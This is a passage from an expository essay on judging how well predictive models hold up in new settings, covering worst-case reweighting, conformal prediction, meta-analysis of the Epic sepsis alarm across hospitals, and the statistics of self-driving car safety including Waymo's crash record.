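The quadratic found a more harmful change in 96 of the 100 runs and took a hundredth of a second, compared with about two seconds for reweighting. Reweighting predicted much lower accuracy than the changes it found produced, as expected from a search that exploits noise.

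In a typical worst-case change, baldness became more common among older women (from 4.7 to 10.9 percent) and less common among young men (from 37.8 to 21.4 percent), and fewer women wore lipstick. The classifier evidently relied on hair and make-up. None of 400 random changes of the same length lowered accuracy as much.

The loss of 3.8 points is for λ = 2, and at λ = 8 the average loss was 23 points. The value 2 also has no obvious meaning in practice. A shift of that size would raise an attribute's probability from 10 percent to about 14 percent if spread evenly over 31 parameters, but to 45 percent if concentrated on one.

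The generated faces also limit what the experiment can show. The method covers changes in how common the recorded attributes are, but not changes in how a bearded face looks through a different camera. Thams and colleagues warn that a worst case over the wrong set of changes can create false confidence.

### The worst subpopulation

Subbaswamy and colleagues let the tester choose which variables may change, which must keep their distribution, and what share of the test data to consider. Their method then finds the subpopulation of that size with the highest average loss, so the tester doesn't have to specify the form of the change. For example, to study changes in how doctors order laboratory tests, the tester can let the ordering vary while keeping the distribution of patients' ages and diseases fixed.

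When nothing has to stay fixed, the worst case is a tail average:

W(a) = q + E[ max(μ(Z) − q, 0) ] / a,

where Z is the set of variables that define subpopulations, μ(Z) is the expected loss given Z, and q is the level that μ(Z) exceeds in a share a of cases. If Z records only day or night, the worst fifth of the test data contains all the night images and an equal number of daytime ones, so W(0.2) is 7 percent. The worst eighth is 80 percent night images and has an error of 10 percent. These are the same worst cases as before, since a subpopulation of share a corresponds to weights of at most 1/a.

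With many variables, the tester has to estimate μ with another model, and errors in that model carry over to W. Subbaswamy and colleagues add a correction based on the difference between actual and predicted losses in the worst group, as do Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*. Li and colleagues argue that the earlier proof is wrong because it treats the cut-off q as a separate estimate without correcting for errors in it. The practical effect is probably small, because a slightly wrong q hardly changes the result. The derivative of the formula with respect to q is 1 − P(μ(Z) > q)/a, which is zero at the correct cut-off.

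Evidence that these worst-case estimates predict performance at real sites is encouraging but limited. Subbaswamy and colleagues used one hospital's data to estimate a sepsis model's worst-case accuracy if test ordering changed. They then checked the model at a second hospital, which ordered the test for 23 percent of patients, compared with 11 percent at the first. Its accuracy there was close to the estimate for a subpopulation with the same ordering rate. However, this check covers only one new hospital, and accuracy is a weak measure here because only 2.1 percent of patients have sepsis, so a model that never predicts it would be 97.9 percent accurate.

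Li and colleagues compared four classifiers of satellite images, all with 59 to 61 percent accuracy on images from before 2013. One model had the lowest average loss, but another, based on CLIP, had the lowest worst-subpopulation loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was the most accurate, at 56 percent compared with 51 to 53 percent for the others. All four models did worst in Africa, where the CLIP model reached 38 percent and the others 31 to 33 percent.

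A worst subpopulation can also be unrealistic. Thams and colleagues give an example in which doctors order a test for 27 percent of healthy patients and 73 percent of sick ones. When the subpopulation is less than 27 percent of the whole, the worst one consists of healthy patients who all had the test and sick patients who never did, which is not how any hospital works.

### Who chooses the size of the set

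A third approach permits any distribution within a set distance of the test data. One common distance is ρ, the average of (w − 1)². It is directly related to the effective sample size, since n_eff = n/(1 + ρ). As long as no weight has to be negative, the worst error within this distance is

average loss + √ρ × standard deviation of the loss.

The half-and-half target is at a distance of 1.8, and the target with 80 percent night images is at 5.4. The next table gives the worst-case error for three kinds of set. Each set is just large enough to include the target named at the top of its column.

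| Permitted changes | Half at night, percent | 80 percent at night, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of night images only | 7 | 10 |
| Any subpopulation of images of the matching size | 15 | 24 |
| Any distribution within the matching distance | 26 | 43 |

The values in the second and third rows are so high because the sets include targets made up largely of images that the classifier gets wrong. If a tester allows any subpopulation that makes up at least 3 percent of the test set, the worst one consists of the 30 misclassified images, and the bound is 100 percent. The same is true of any classifier with a 3 percent error rate, however well it performs at night, so the bound gives no information beyond the average error.

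Li and colleagues suggest two ways of choosing the group size. The tester can pick the smallest group on which the model must perform well. In their data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the least common racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5 percent. At that size, the worst-case loss was up to six times the average. Alternatively, the tester can set the highest acceptable error and report the smallest share at which the worst-case error stays below that limit. With a limit of 5 percent in the day-and-night example, that share is one third, and a customer can judge whether that is small enough.

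The second option is more honest when nobody can defend a particular size, but it leaves the difficult decision to the customer. If developers decide which changes are plausible after seeing the results, they can shrink the set until the model passes. The people who know the sites should therefore set the limits before the test, using records of past variation. If night images made up between 5 and 60 percent of use at 40 existing sites, a limit of 60 percent has a clear basis, and a new site from the same population has at most one chance in 41 of exceeding it. Few organisations have comparable records for a distance of 1.8 or a δ of length 2. This is the strongest reason to prefer named changes, although they omit any change that nobody thought of.

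### Bounding individual errors with conformal prediction

All these bounds concern an average error over many images. Conformal prediction, which put a margin around each boiling prediction, can instead give each image a set of possible labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. The tester first defines a score for how poorly a label fits an image, for example one minus the model's probability for that label. On n labelled calibration images, the tester calculates the score of the correct label and takes as the threshold the score with rank

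(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

counting from the smallest, where α is the permitted share of misses. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th score. If the new image comes from the same distribution, its correct label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so the set misses it at most 10 percent of the time. A face classifier that returns both "man" and "woman" is in effect passing the case to a person.

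This guarantee fails when the mix changes. Suppose the threshold for the classifier above is 0.5, so the set misses the right label exactly when the classifier is wrong. The sets contain the right label 97 percent of the time on the test mix, but 93 percent of the time when half the images were taken at night.

In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift. Their version counts each calibration score in proportion to its importance weight and assigns the new image's weight to a score of infinity. The threshold is the lowest value for which the scores at or below it hold at least a share 1 − α of the total weight. If the new image's weight exceeds a share α of the total, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every label, which is a sensible response to an unfamiliar input. The guarantee requires the true weights, but analysts usually have to estimate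 them.

Reliability on average can also hide failure on one class. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* reports a test in which a classifier was calibrated on clip art and then used to label photographs of 65 kinds of object. Its prediction sets contained the right label 98 percent of the time on average, but only 19 percent for the worst class. Calibrating a separate threshold for each class, still on clip art, raised the figure for the worst class to 86 percent. The same method barely helped when the data came from a different motion sensor, and the source data did not indicate beforehand whether it would work.

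The paper's solution is to label target examples of every class and set each threshold with Wilks's method from reactor safety, dividing the permitted risk among the K classes. A class needs at least

ln(δ/(2K)) / ln(1 − α)

labels, rounded up, before its threshold is finite, where δ is now the permitted risk that any class falls short. For 90 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence, that is 42 labels per class with two classes, 74 with 60 classes and 91 with 345. Below this number the only safe set contains the class every time, which is valid but useless.

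Small sets require more labels than the minimum. With 60 classes and 79 labels per class, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration on the same labels, though ordinary calibration lacks the joint guarantee. With 149 labels per class, they were still 2.3 times as large. The number of labels needed per class is proportional to log(K)/ε², where K is the number of classes and ε is the desired precision. The log(K) factor comes from having to get all the classes right at once. The paper proves that no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate. Going from 60 to 120 classes adds only about 17 percent to the labels needed for each class.

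Rare classes further increase the total number of labels needed. Labelling 91 examples from each of 345 classes takes 31,395 labels. In a simulation where the most common classes were ten times as frequent as the rarest, labelling that many randomly drawn examples still left 59 percent of the classes without a finite threshold.

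## A sepsis alarm at the next hospital

When a model already runs at many sites, a new customer can study its results there instead of imagining how conditions might change. The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-studied example. It is an alarm that the US company Epic Systems supplies with its electronic health records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. The model calculates a risk score from each patient's record every 15 minutes. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

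### The first version at Michigan

The usual measure of such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Suppose three patients with sepsis score 9, 6 and 3, and four patients without it score 7, 4, 2 and 1. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

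Epic's documentation gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*). *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan, using 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, 2,552 of them with sepsis. With the alarm threshold set to a score of 6, the model flagged 18 percent of stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67 percent. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 stays with an alarm.

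Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it reduces false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold also misses more cases, and the choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUC, which does not depend on it. The definition of sepsis better explains part of the gap. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the model had an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 on the same 198,494 hospital visits, depending on which of three standard definitions applied.

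### Correcting a constant error in the risk

A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, among 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10 percent, far more or far fewer than 10 may have the outcome. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, its average predicted risk was 5.6 percent, while 4.1 percent of patients died. By 2011, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6 percent, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8 percent. The AUC showed no systematic decline over those years.

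The gap in 2011 is a model bias of 4.8 percentage points, and a hospital can estimate such a bias from a few of its own outcomes. If 14 of 500 patients died, the 95 percent range for the bias would be about 4.8 ± 1.4 points. To correct it, the hospital adds a constant a to every patient's log-odds:

corrected log-odds = predicted log-odds + a.

The correction adds a constant, a, to the log-odds of each patient's predicted risk, with a set so that the predicted number of deaths equals the observed number. For the 2011 figures, a is about −1.05, which lowers a predicted risk of 20 percent to 8 percent. The correction leaves the order of the patients unchanged, so it cannot improve the AUC.

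A constant is also not enough when the error depends on the risk itself. The analyst can then fit

corrected log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds,

where b is the calibration slope. A slope below 1 means that the model's high risks are too high and its low risks too low. For a model of deaths from COVID-19, Van Calster and colleagues report an average slope of 0.50 across 24 groups of patients. Estimating a slope takes more data than estimating a constant. Their rule of thumb for a validation study is at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome.

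### Performance since 2021

Patel and colleagues pooled eleven results for the first version of the sepsis model. The AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and averaged 0.65. Nine of the results came from one hospital network. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in the network's hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

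The first version seemed more predictive than it was because it used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise after a doctor had already suspected an infection. Dutta and colleagues cite a later study in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the study counted only predictions made before treatment.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems, all of which had trained it this way. To compare the sites, they set the alarm at each one to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

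| Health system | AUC | Score at which the alarm sounds | Flagged patients who developed sepsis, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20 |

The second version is clearly better than the first, which ran silently on the same patients and had lower AUCs at every site, from 0.65 to 0.84. However, a hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 might catch far more or far fewer than 60 percent of its cases, since the threshold needed to catch 60 percent at Michigan was 14. Most alarms are still false, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

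The higher AUCs are also partly due to which patients were included. In Dutta and colleagues' data, 68 percent of visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted. These patients are usually easy to rank below patients with sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 over all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The 2021 Michigan figure of 0.63 covered only hospital stays, so comparing it with 0.82 exaggerates the improvement.

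In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version of the sepsis alarm, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

### From eight hospitals to the ninth

Random-effects meta-analysis uses results from several hospitals to predict the result at another, treating the hospitals as the sampled units. Let yᵢ be the AUC measured at hospital i. The method assumes that

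yᵢ = μᵢ + eᵢ,

where μᵢ is the hospital's true AUC and eᵢ is sampling error with standard deviation sᵢ, which shrinks as the hospital tests more patients. The true values μᵢ vary around an overall mean μ with standard deviation τ (tau). Testing more patients does not reduce τ, because it describes real differences between hospitals.

Suppose eight hospitals report AUCs with a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.057, and each result has a sampling error of about 0.026. Sampling error accounts for part of the variance in the results, and the rest is τ²:

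τ = √(0.057² − 0.026²) ≈ 0.05.

The standard error of the mean is 0.057/√8, or about 0.02. (If some hospitals test more patients than others, the analyst weights each result by 1/(sᵢ² + τ²).)

For a ninth hospital with true value μ_new, the error in using the estimated mean m as a prediction is

μ_new − m = (μ_new − μ) − (m − μ).

The first bracket has variance τ² and the second has variance SE², where SE is the standard error of the mean. The ninth hospital played no part in estimating m, so the two are independent and their variances add. If the true values follow a normal curve, the 95 percent prediction interval is

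m ± t √(τ² + SE²).

If τ were known exactly, t would be 1.96. Because analysts have to estimate τ, *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) takes t from Student's distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of hospitals. For eight hospitals, t is 2.45.

| What the range should cover | Calculation | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
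| The average over all such hospitals | 0.72 ± 2.45 × 0.02 | 0.67 to 0.77 |
| The true AUC at the next hospital | 0.72 ± 2.45 × √(0.05² + 0.02²) | 0.59 to 0.85 |
| The AUC the next hospital will measure in a similar test | 0.72 ± 2.45 × √(0.05² + 0.02² + 0.026²) | 0.57 to 0.87 |

A hospital that reads only the first row would expect a mediocre model, but the model could be good or nearly useless there. With 50 hospitals, the second range would narrow to between 0.62 and 0.82. Adding more would hardly narrow it further, because the model's performance really does vary between hospitals.

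### How far to trust the interval

The formula assumes that nobody could say beforehand whether the next hospital would do better or worse than the others. Higgins and colleagues call this exchangeability. They consider it a mistake to think of the studies as a random sample, and they advise against assuming exchangeability when a known characteristic affects the result.

For the eleven results from the first version of the sepsis model, the same method gives a prediction interval of about 0.50 to 0.80. But nine of the results came from one network and the other two from the University of Michigan, so they represent only two organisations. A cancer hospital should also expect a value near the lower end of the interval, since the model did worse where cancer was common. With enough sites, an analyst could account for each site's share of cancer patients and use the interval for the remaining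 variation.

The assumption of a normal curve can fail too, since an AUC cannot exceed 1. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, simulated sets of 1,000 studies with 500,000 patients each, so that sampling error was negligible. The AUCs were often skewed, and their logits, ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)), were closer to normal. For a heart disease model in 25 general practices, using the logit scale changed the prediction interval from 0.69–0.97 to 0.67–0.92. In the eight-hospital example, the interval becomes 0.57 to 0.83. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution shape, gives a wider interval of 0.50 to 0.94, even if the mean and τ are known exactly.

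The number of sites is often the most serious limitation. Eight hospitals narrow τ only to roughly 0.03 to 0.10. For the four health systems that tested the second version, the formula gives an interval of 0.65 to 1.09, but values above 1 are impossible. Calculating it on the logit scale gives 0.48 to 0.98, so four sites provide almost no information about a fifth. Adding the 0.89 that Dutta and colleagues found at Mass General Brigham, a fifth health system, narrows the interval to 0.67 to 0.96.

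A 95 percent prediction interval with correct coverage includes 95 percent of new sites on average over many meta-analyses, but a particular interval may cover far fewer if its estimate of τ happens to be low. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* urges caution for this kind of reason, even when average coverage is about right.

### Can a model ever be validated?

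Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a prediction model once and for all, because patients and measurements vary between places and over time. For the COVID-19 model, results from 16 countries gave a prediction interval for the AUC of 0.63 to 0.87. The interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.23 to 1.89, so the next hospital might see anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to almost twice as many.

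Differences in measurement can be just as damaging. One neural network detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients who were alike in age, other personal characteristics and hospital variables such as the type of scanner, the AUC dropped to 0.52. The network had apparently relied more on those variables than on the bones. Van Calster and colleagues add that good results at dozens of sites would be reassuring but would not guarantee good results at a new site or in the future.

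Although this argument rules out a universal claim, a hospital only needs to know the model's error on its own patients, which a local test can measure. With 100 sepsis cases among about 1,400 stays, a hospital can estimate an AUC near 0.72 to within about 0.06, less than half the uncertainty of the prediction from eight other hospitals. Collecting these stays would take less than two weeks at the admission rate in the 2021 Michigan study, although a longer test would cover more seasons. Patel and colleagues recommend first running the model without showing staff the scores, and budgeting for continued monitoring. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend local validation, monitoring and updating, so they disagree with the defenders of local checks mainly about what "validated" should mean.

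Results from other hospitals remain useful after the local test. Suppose the hospital measures an AUC of 0.66 with a standard error of 0.03, after expecting 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.054 based on the other eight hospitals. Weighting each figure by one over its variance gives the local result about three quarters of the weight and produces a combined estimate of 0.67, with a standard error of 0.026.

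Monitoring should track calibration as well as the AUC. In one set of models that predicted kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals, the AUC stayed near 0.75 from 2003 to 2012 while the models increasingly overestimated the risk. A simple check is to compare the predicted and observed numbers of cases each quarter. If a well-calibrated model predicts 100 cases, the observed number will vary by chance, usually between about 80 and 120.

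This check becomes harder to interpret once staff act on the alarm. If early treatment prevents deaths, a model that predicts deaths will appear to overestimate the risk, and lowering its predictions could remove the warnings that led to that treatment. The sepsis alarm can have the opposite problem, because it may prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. These are part of the definition of sepsis in the four-system study, so a false alarm could make a patient without sepsis more likely to be counted as a case. Wong and colleagues (2026) looked for such an effect by comparing sepsis rates before and after the second version went live, and found no significant change. But all four sites had already used the first version's alarms, so the comparison cannot show what happens when a hospital introduces its first alarm.

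## Failure rates of self-driving cars on new roads

Fatal crashes are so rare that a company testing self-driving cars may wait years for one, whereas a hospital can collect 100 sepsis cases in two weeks. In 2013, drivers in the United States covered nearly three trillion miles and 32,719 people died on the roads, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Engineers therefore have few or no failures from which to judge whether a self-driving car is safer than a human driver.

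### Bounding a rate from the distance driven

The simplest approach assumes that every mile carries the same small probability of failure, whatever happened in other miles. Under this assumption, the rule of three gives an upper 95 percent confidence bound of about 3/m on the rate of fatal crashes per mile after m miles without one. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show the same for the injury rate.

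Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have a 78 percent chance of at least one. One death raises the bound to about 4.7/m and the required distance to 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a car with a fatality rate 20 percent below the human rate would have to drive 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of proving the difference.

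In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made a more general argument about software on which lives depend. Showing that an aircraft's software fails no more than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running at once. They also rejected two shortcuts. The first, extrapolating from the falling failure rate as engineers fix faults, still requires too much testing. The second, running several separately written programs side by side, helps only if the programs fail independently, and confirming that at such low rates would take as long as the original test.

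Cars have a much easier target. At 25 miles per hour, the human fatality rate is about one death per 3.7 million hours, and a company with thousands of cars can drive that many hours. However, it drives most of them while carrying passengers, after already deciding that the cars are safe enough.

### The operational profile

The operational profile is how often each situation, such as rain, a left turn across traffic or a stopped school bus, occurs in use. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Thomas, 2016) pointed out that the mileage calculation holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers face.

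Let pᵢ be the share of test miles in situation i, qᵢ its share in use, and λᵢ the failure rate there. Then

rate in use = Σ qᵢλᵢ ≤ (largest qᵢ/pᵢ) × Σ pᵢλᵢ.

The failure rate on new roads is at most the rate under test conditions multiplied by the largest factor by which any situation becomes more common, so the upper bound rises by that factor. Suppose a car drives 275 million miles without a death, 2 percent of them in heavy rain, and then moves to a city where 20 percent of miles are in heavy rain. The bound rises tenfold, from 1.09 to 10.9 deaths per 100 million miles, because all the risk could be in the rain and 5.5 million rainy test miles are too few to rule that out. If the new city has snow and the test had none, the test gives no upper bound on the death rate in that city.

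Reweighting can estimate an image classifier's error under a new mix of conditions, but it doesn't help here because there are no failures to reweight. A software update can change the failure rates λᵢ themselves, so miles driven with the old version don't bound the new version's failure rate without a further assumption.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Besides road tests, developers have evidence from simulations, track tests and checks on simple backup systems that can stop the car. Bayesian inference can combine all of this evidence. The analyst expresses beliefs held before the road test as a prior distribution over possible failure rates, then updates it with the test results. When the test produces no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail.

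*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem with conservative Bayesian inference. The analyst states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

In the example, the developer believes with probability θ that the fatality rate is at most ε = 1.09 per 10 billion miles, one hundredth of the human rate p. The developer does not specify how the remaining probability, 1 − θ, is spread over higher rates. The goal is to show that the fatality rate is at most p.

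Many priors fit this belief. A test without deaths favours low rates, so the least favourable prior makes the good car as bad as the belief allows, with a rate of exactly ε. It makes the bad car as hard to detect as possible, with a rate just above p. After n miles without a death, the claim is therefore true with a probability of at least

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives

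n = [ln 19 − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (p − ε).

| Prior belief that the car meets the goal (θ), percent | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10 | 476 million |
| 50 | 273 million |
| 90 | 69 million |
| 95 | None |

Strong prior evidence can thus reduce the required test driving by about 200 million miles compared with Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The last row shows the danger of relying on prior evidence, since a developer who is already 95 percent sure doesn't have to drive at all. If a developer assumed a prior confidence of 90 percent but the evidence justified only 10 percent, the guaranteed confidence after 69 million miles would be 19 percent instead of 95. A car as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47 percent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death.

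A death during the test changes which prior is least favourable. That prior now gives the good car the lowest rate that Zhao and colleagues consider possible, one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because a car that safe would be very unlikely to have a death during the test. With θ at 90 percent, the required distance rises from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles, far more than the 435 million needed without any prior. If the lowest possible rate were one in 10¹² miles, the required distance would be about 0.9 billion miles, so the choice of lowest rate, which had no effect before the death, now has a large one.

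Zhao and colleagues use the same approach for a new city or software version. The analyst also specifies a probability φ that the car is at least as safe there as in the first city. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in the first city without a death, with θ at 90 percent. If φ is 100 percent, it needs no further miles. At 99 percent it needs 19 million more, and at 80 percent about 170 million. It needs more miles when φ is below 100 percent because the least favourable prior then includes a chance that the car is nearly perfect in the first city and slightly worse than a human driver in the second. More miles in the first city cannot rule this out, and beyond a certain point they make it more likely.

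### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The table compares their crashes per million miles with a benchmark for human drivers on the same kinds of street. The ranges are exact Poisson limits for the roughly 183, 80 and 3 crashes that Waymo's figures imply.

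| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | 95 percent range | Human benchmark | Difference, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 | −82 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 | −82 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.03 | 0.21 | −95 |

The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where the benchmark predicts 404. They had 88 rear-end crashes where it predicts 169.

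An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found a lower crash rate, over fewer miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Their crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

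### Adjusting the human benchmark

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. The method follows peer-reviewed work, most recently *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), which covered 56.7 million miles.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers collide, the miles driven by both are in the denominator of the crash rate, so both vehicles have to be in the numerator. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting each crash once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

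Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive. It divides each city into small areas and averages the human crash rates, weighting each area by its share of Waymo's miles. Suppose people crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times per million miles in the suburbs. If people do 20 percent of their driving downtown, their average rate is 2.8. If robotaxis do 70 percent of their driving downtown, the adjusted benchmark is 4.8. A robotaxi rate of 2.4 would then be 50 percent below the adjusted benchmark, compared with 14 percent below the unadjusted average.

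The benchmark has no similar adjustment for time of day, because the traffic counts are annual averages. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's real advantage is larger than reported, and if they do a smaller share, the advantage is smaller than reported.

Waymo also raises the injury benchmark because an estimated 32 percent of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be 2.56 instead of 3.77, and the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent. The 32 percent is a national estimate, and reporting may differ between cities. The other two benchmarks in the table are not corrected, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to Waymo.

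### Reporting thresholds and empty cars

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Until the rules changed in 2025, they covered even minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside at the entrance to a parking lot. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) judged that only 22 percent of 736 reported crashes were serious enough for a typical driver to call the police. Judgements about which crashes are serious enough to count can change the results considerably.

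*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) shows that a comparison of driverless and human crashes can reverse depending on which tows count as signs of a serious crash. In 791 of the reported crashes, only the automated vehicle needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. Operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted any tow, sideswipes between vehicles going the same way made up 2.2 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, the ratio fell to 0.34.

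Empty cars also complicate the comparison with human drivers, because about half of the driverless crashes happened with no passenger on board. Among the more serious driverless crashes, 28 percent injured someone, compared with 66 percent for human drivers. The share was 44 percent when the driverless car had a passenger, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82 percent, the same as injury crashes, which is a good answer to the claim that empty seats explain most of Waymo's advantage.

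### New cities and new software

Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, and chance could easily explain this variation. The benchmark rate for human drivers varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The percentage reduction, which ranges from 65 to 90 percent, therefore depends more on the human rate than on Waymo's.

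Crashes of any severity are much harder to predict. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) estimated crash rates from 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin between June 2025 and April 2026. The combined rate for the other three cities studied would predict about 345 crashes in Phoenix, but 134 occurred.

Jang built a model that estimates a city's crash rate using data from cities with similar roads and populations. For cities without local data, its 95 percent ranges are wide: 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles in Denver and 0.05 to 11.3 in Miami. Its central estimates, around 1, are well below the rate in every city that supplied the data, apparently because they leave out the effect of the software version behind most of the crashes. For the four cities studied, accounting for similarity did not give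 better predictions than treating the cities as interchangeable. Jang's simulations suggest that it would take about twelve cities to show a benefit.

Software updates are harder to assess because Waymo combines the results from all versions, noting that smaller groups would give less precise results. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, a standard test at the 5 percent level would still miss the change about three times in ten after 10 million miles.

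Crash rates can also miss a fault. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the fix had worked, since most of the reported incidents happened after the fix was installed. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so these incidents don't appear in its crash rates.

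Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a case in Austin in which the car stopped and sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The crash record therefore depends on the remote staff as well as the software, and a change in staffing or training could alter it.

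### What 271 million miles can support

There is good evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on surface streets in these five areas. The difference would disappear only if the human benchmark were 5.6 times too high, and removing the benchmark's correction for unreported crashes lowers it only by a factor of 1.5. The result for serious injuries is also convincing, although it depends on only three crashes. Waymo marks a case as unknown if it cannot obtain the police report, so that count could be too low, but two more serious crashes would still leave a reduction of 91 percent.

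None of the five cities gets regular snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways, so this evidence doesn't extend to snowy cities or freeway driving. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites. The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. It is still unknown whether the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver, because nobody records how many miles such people drive.

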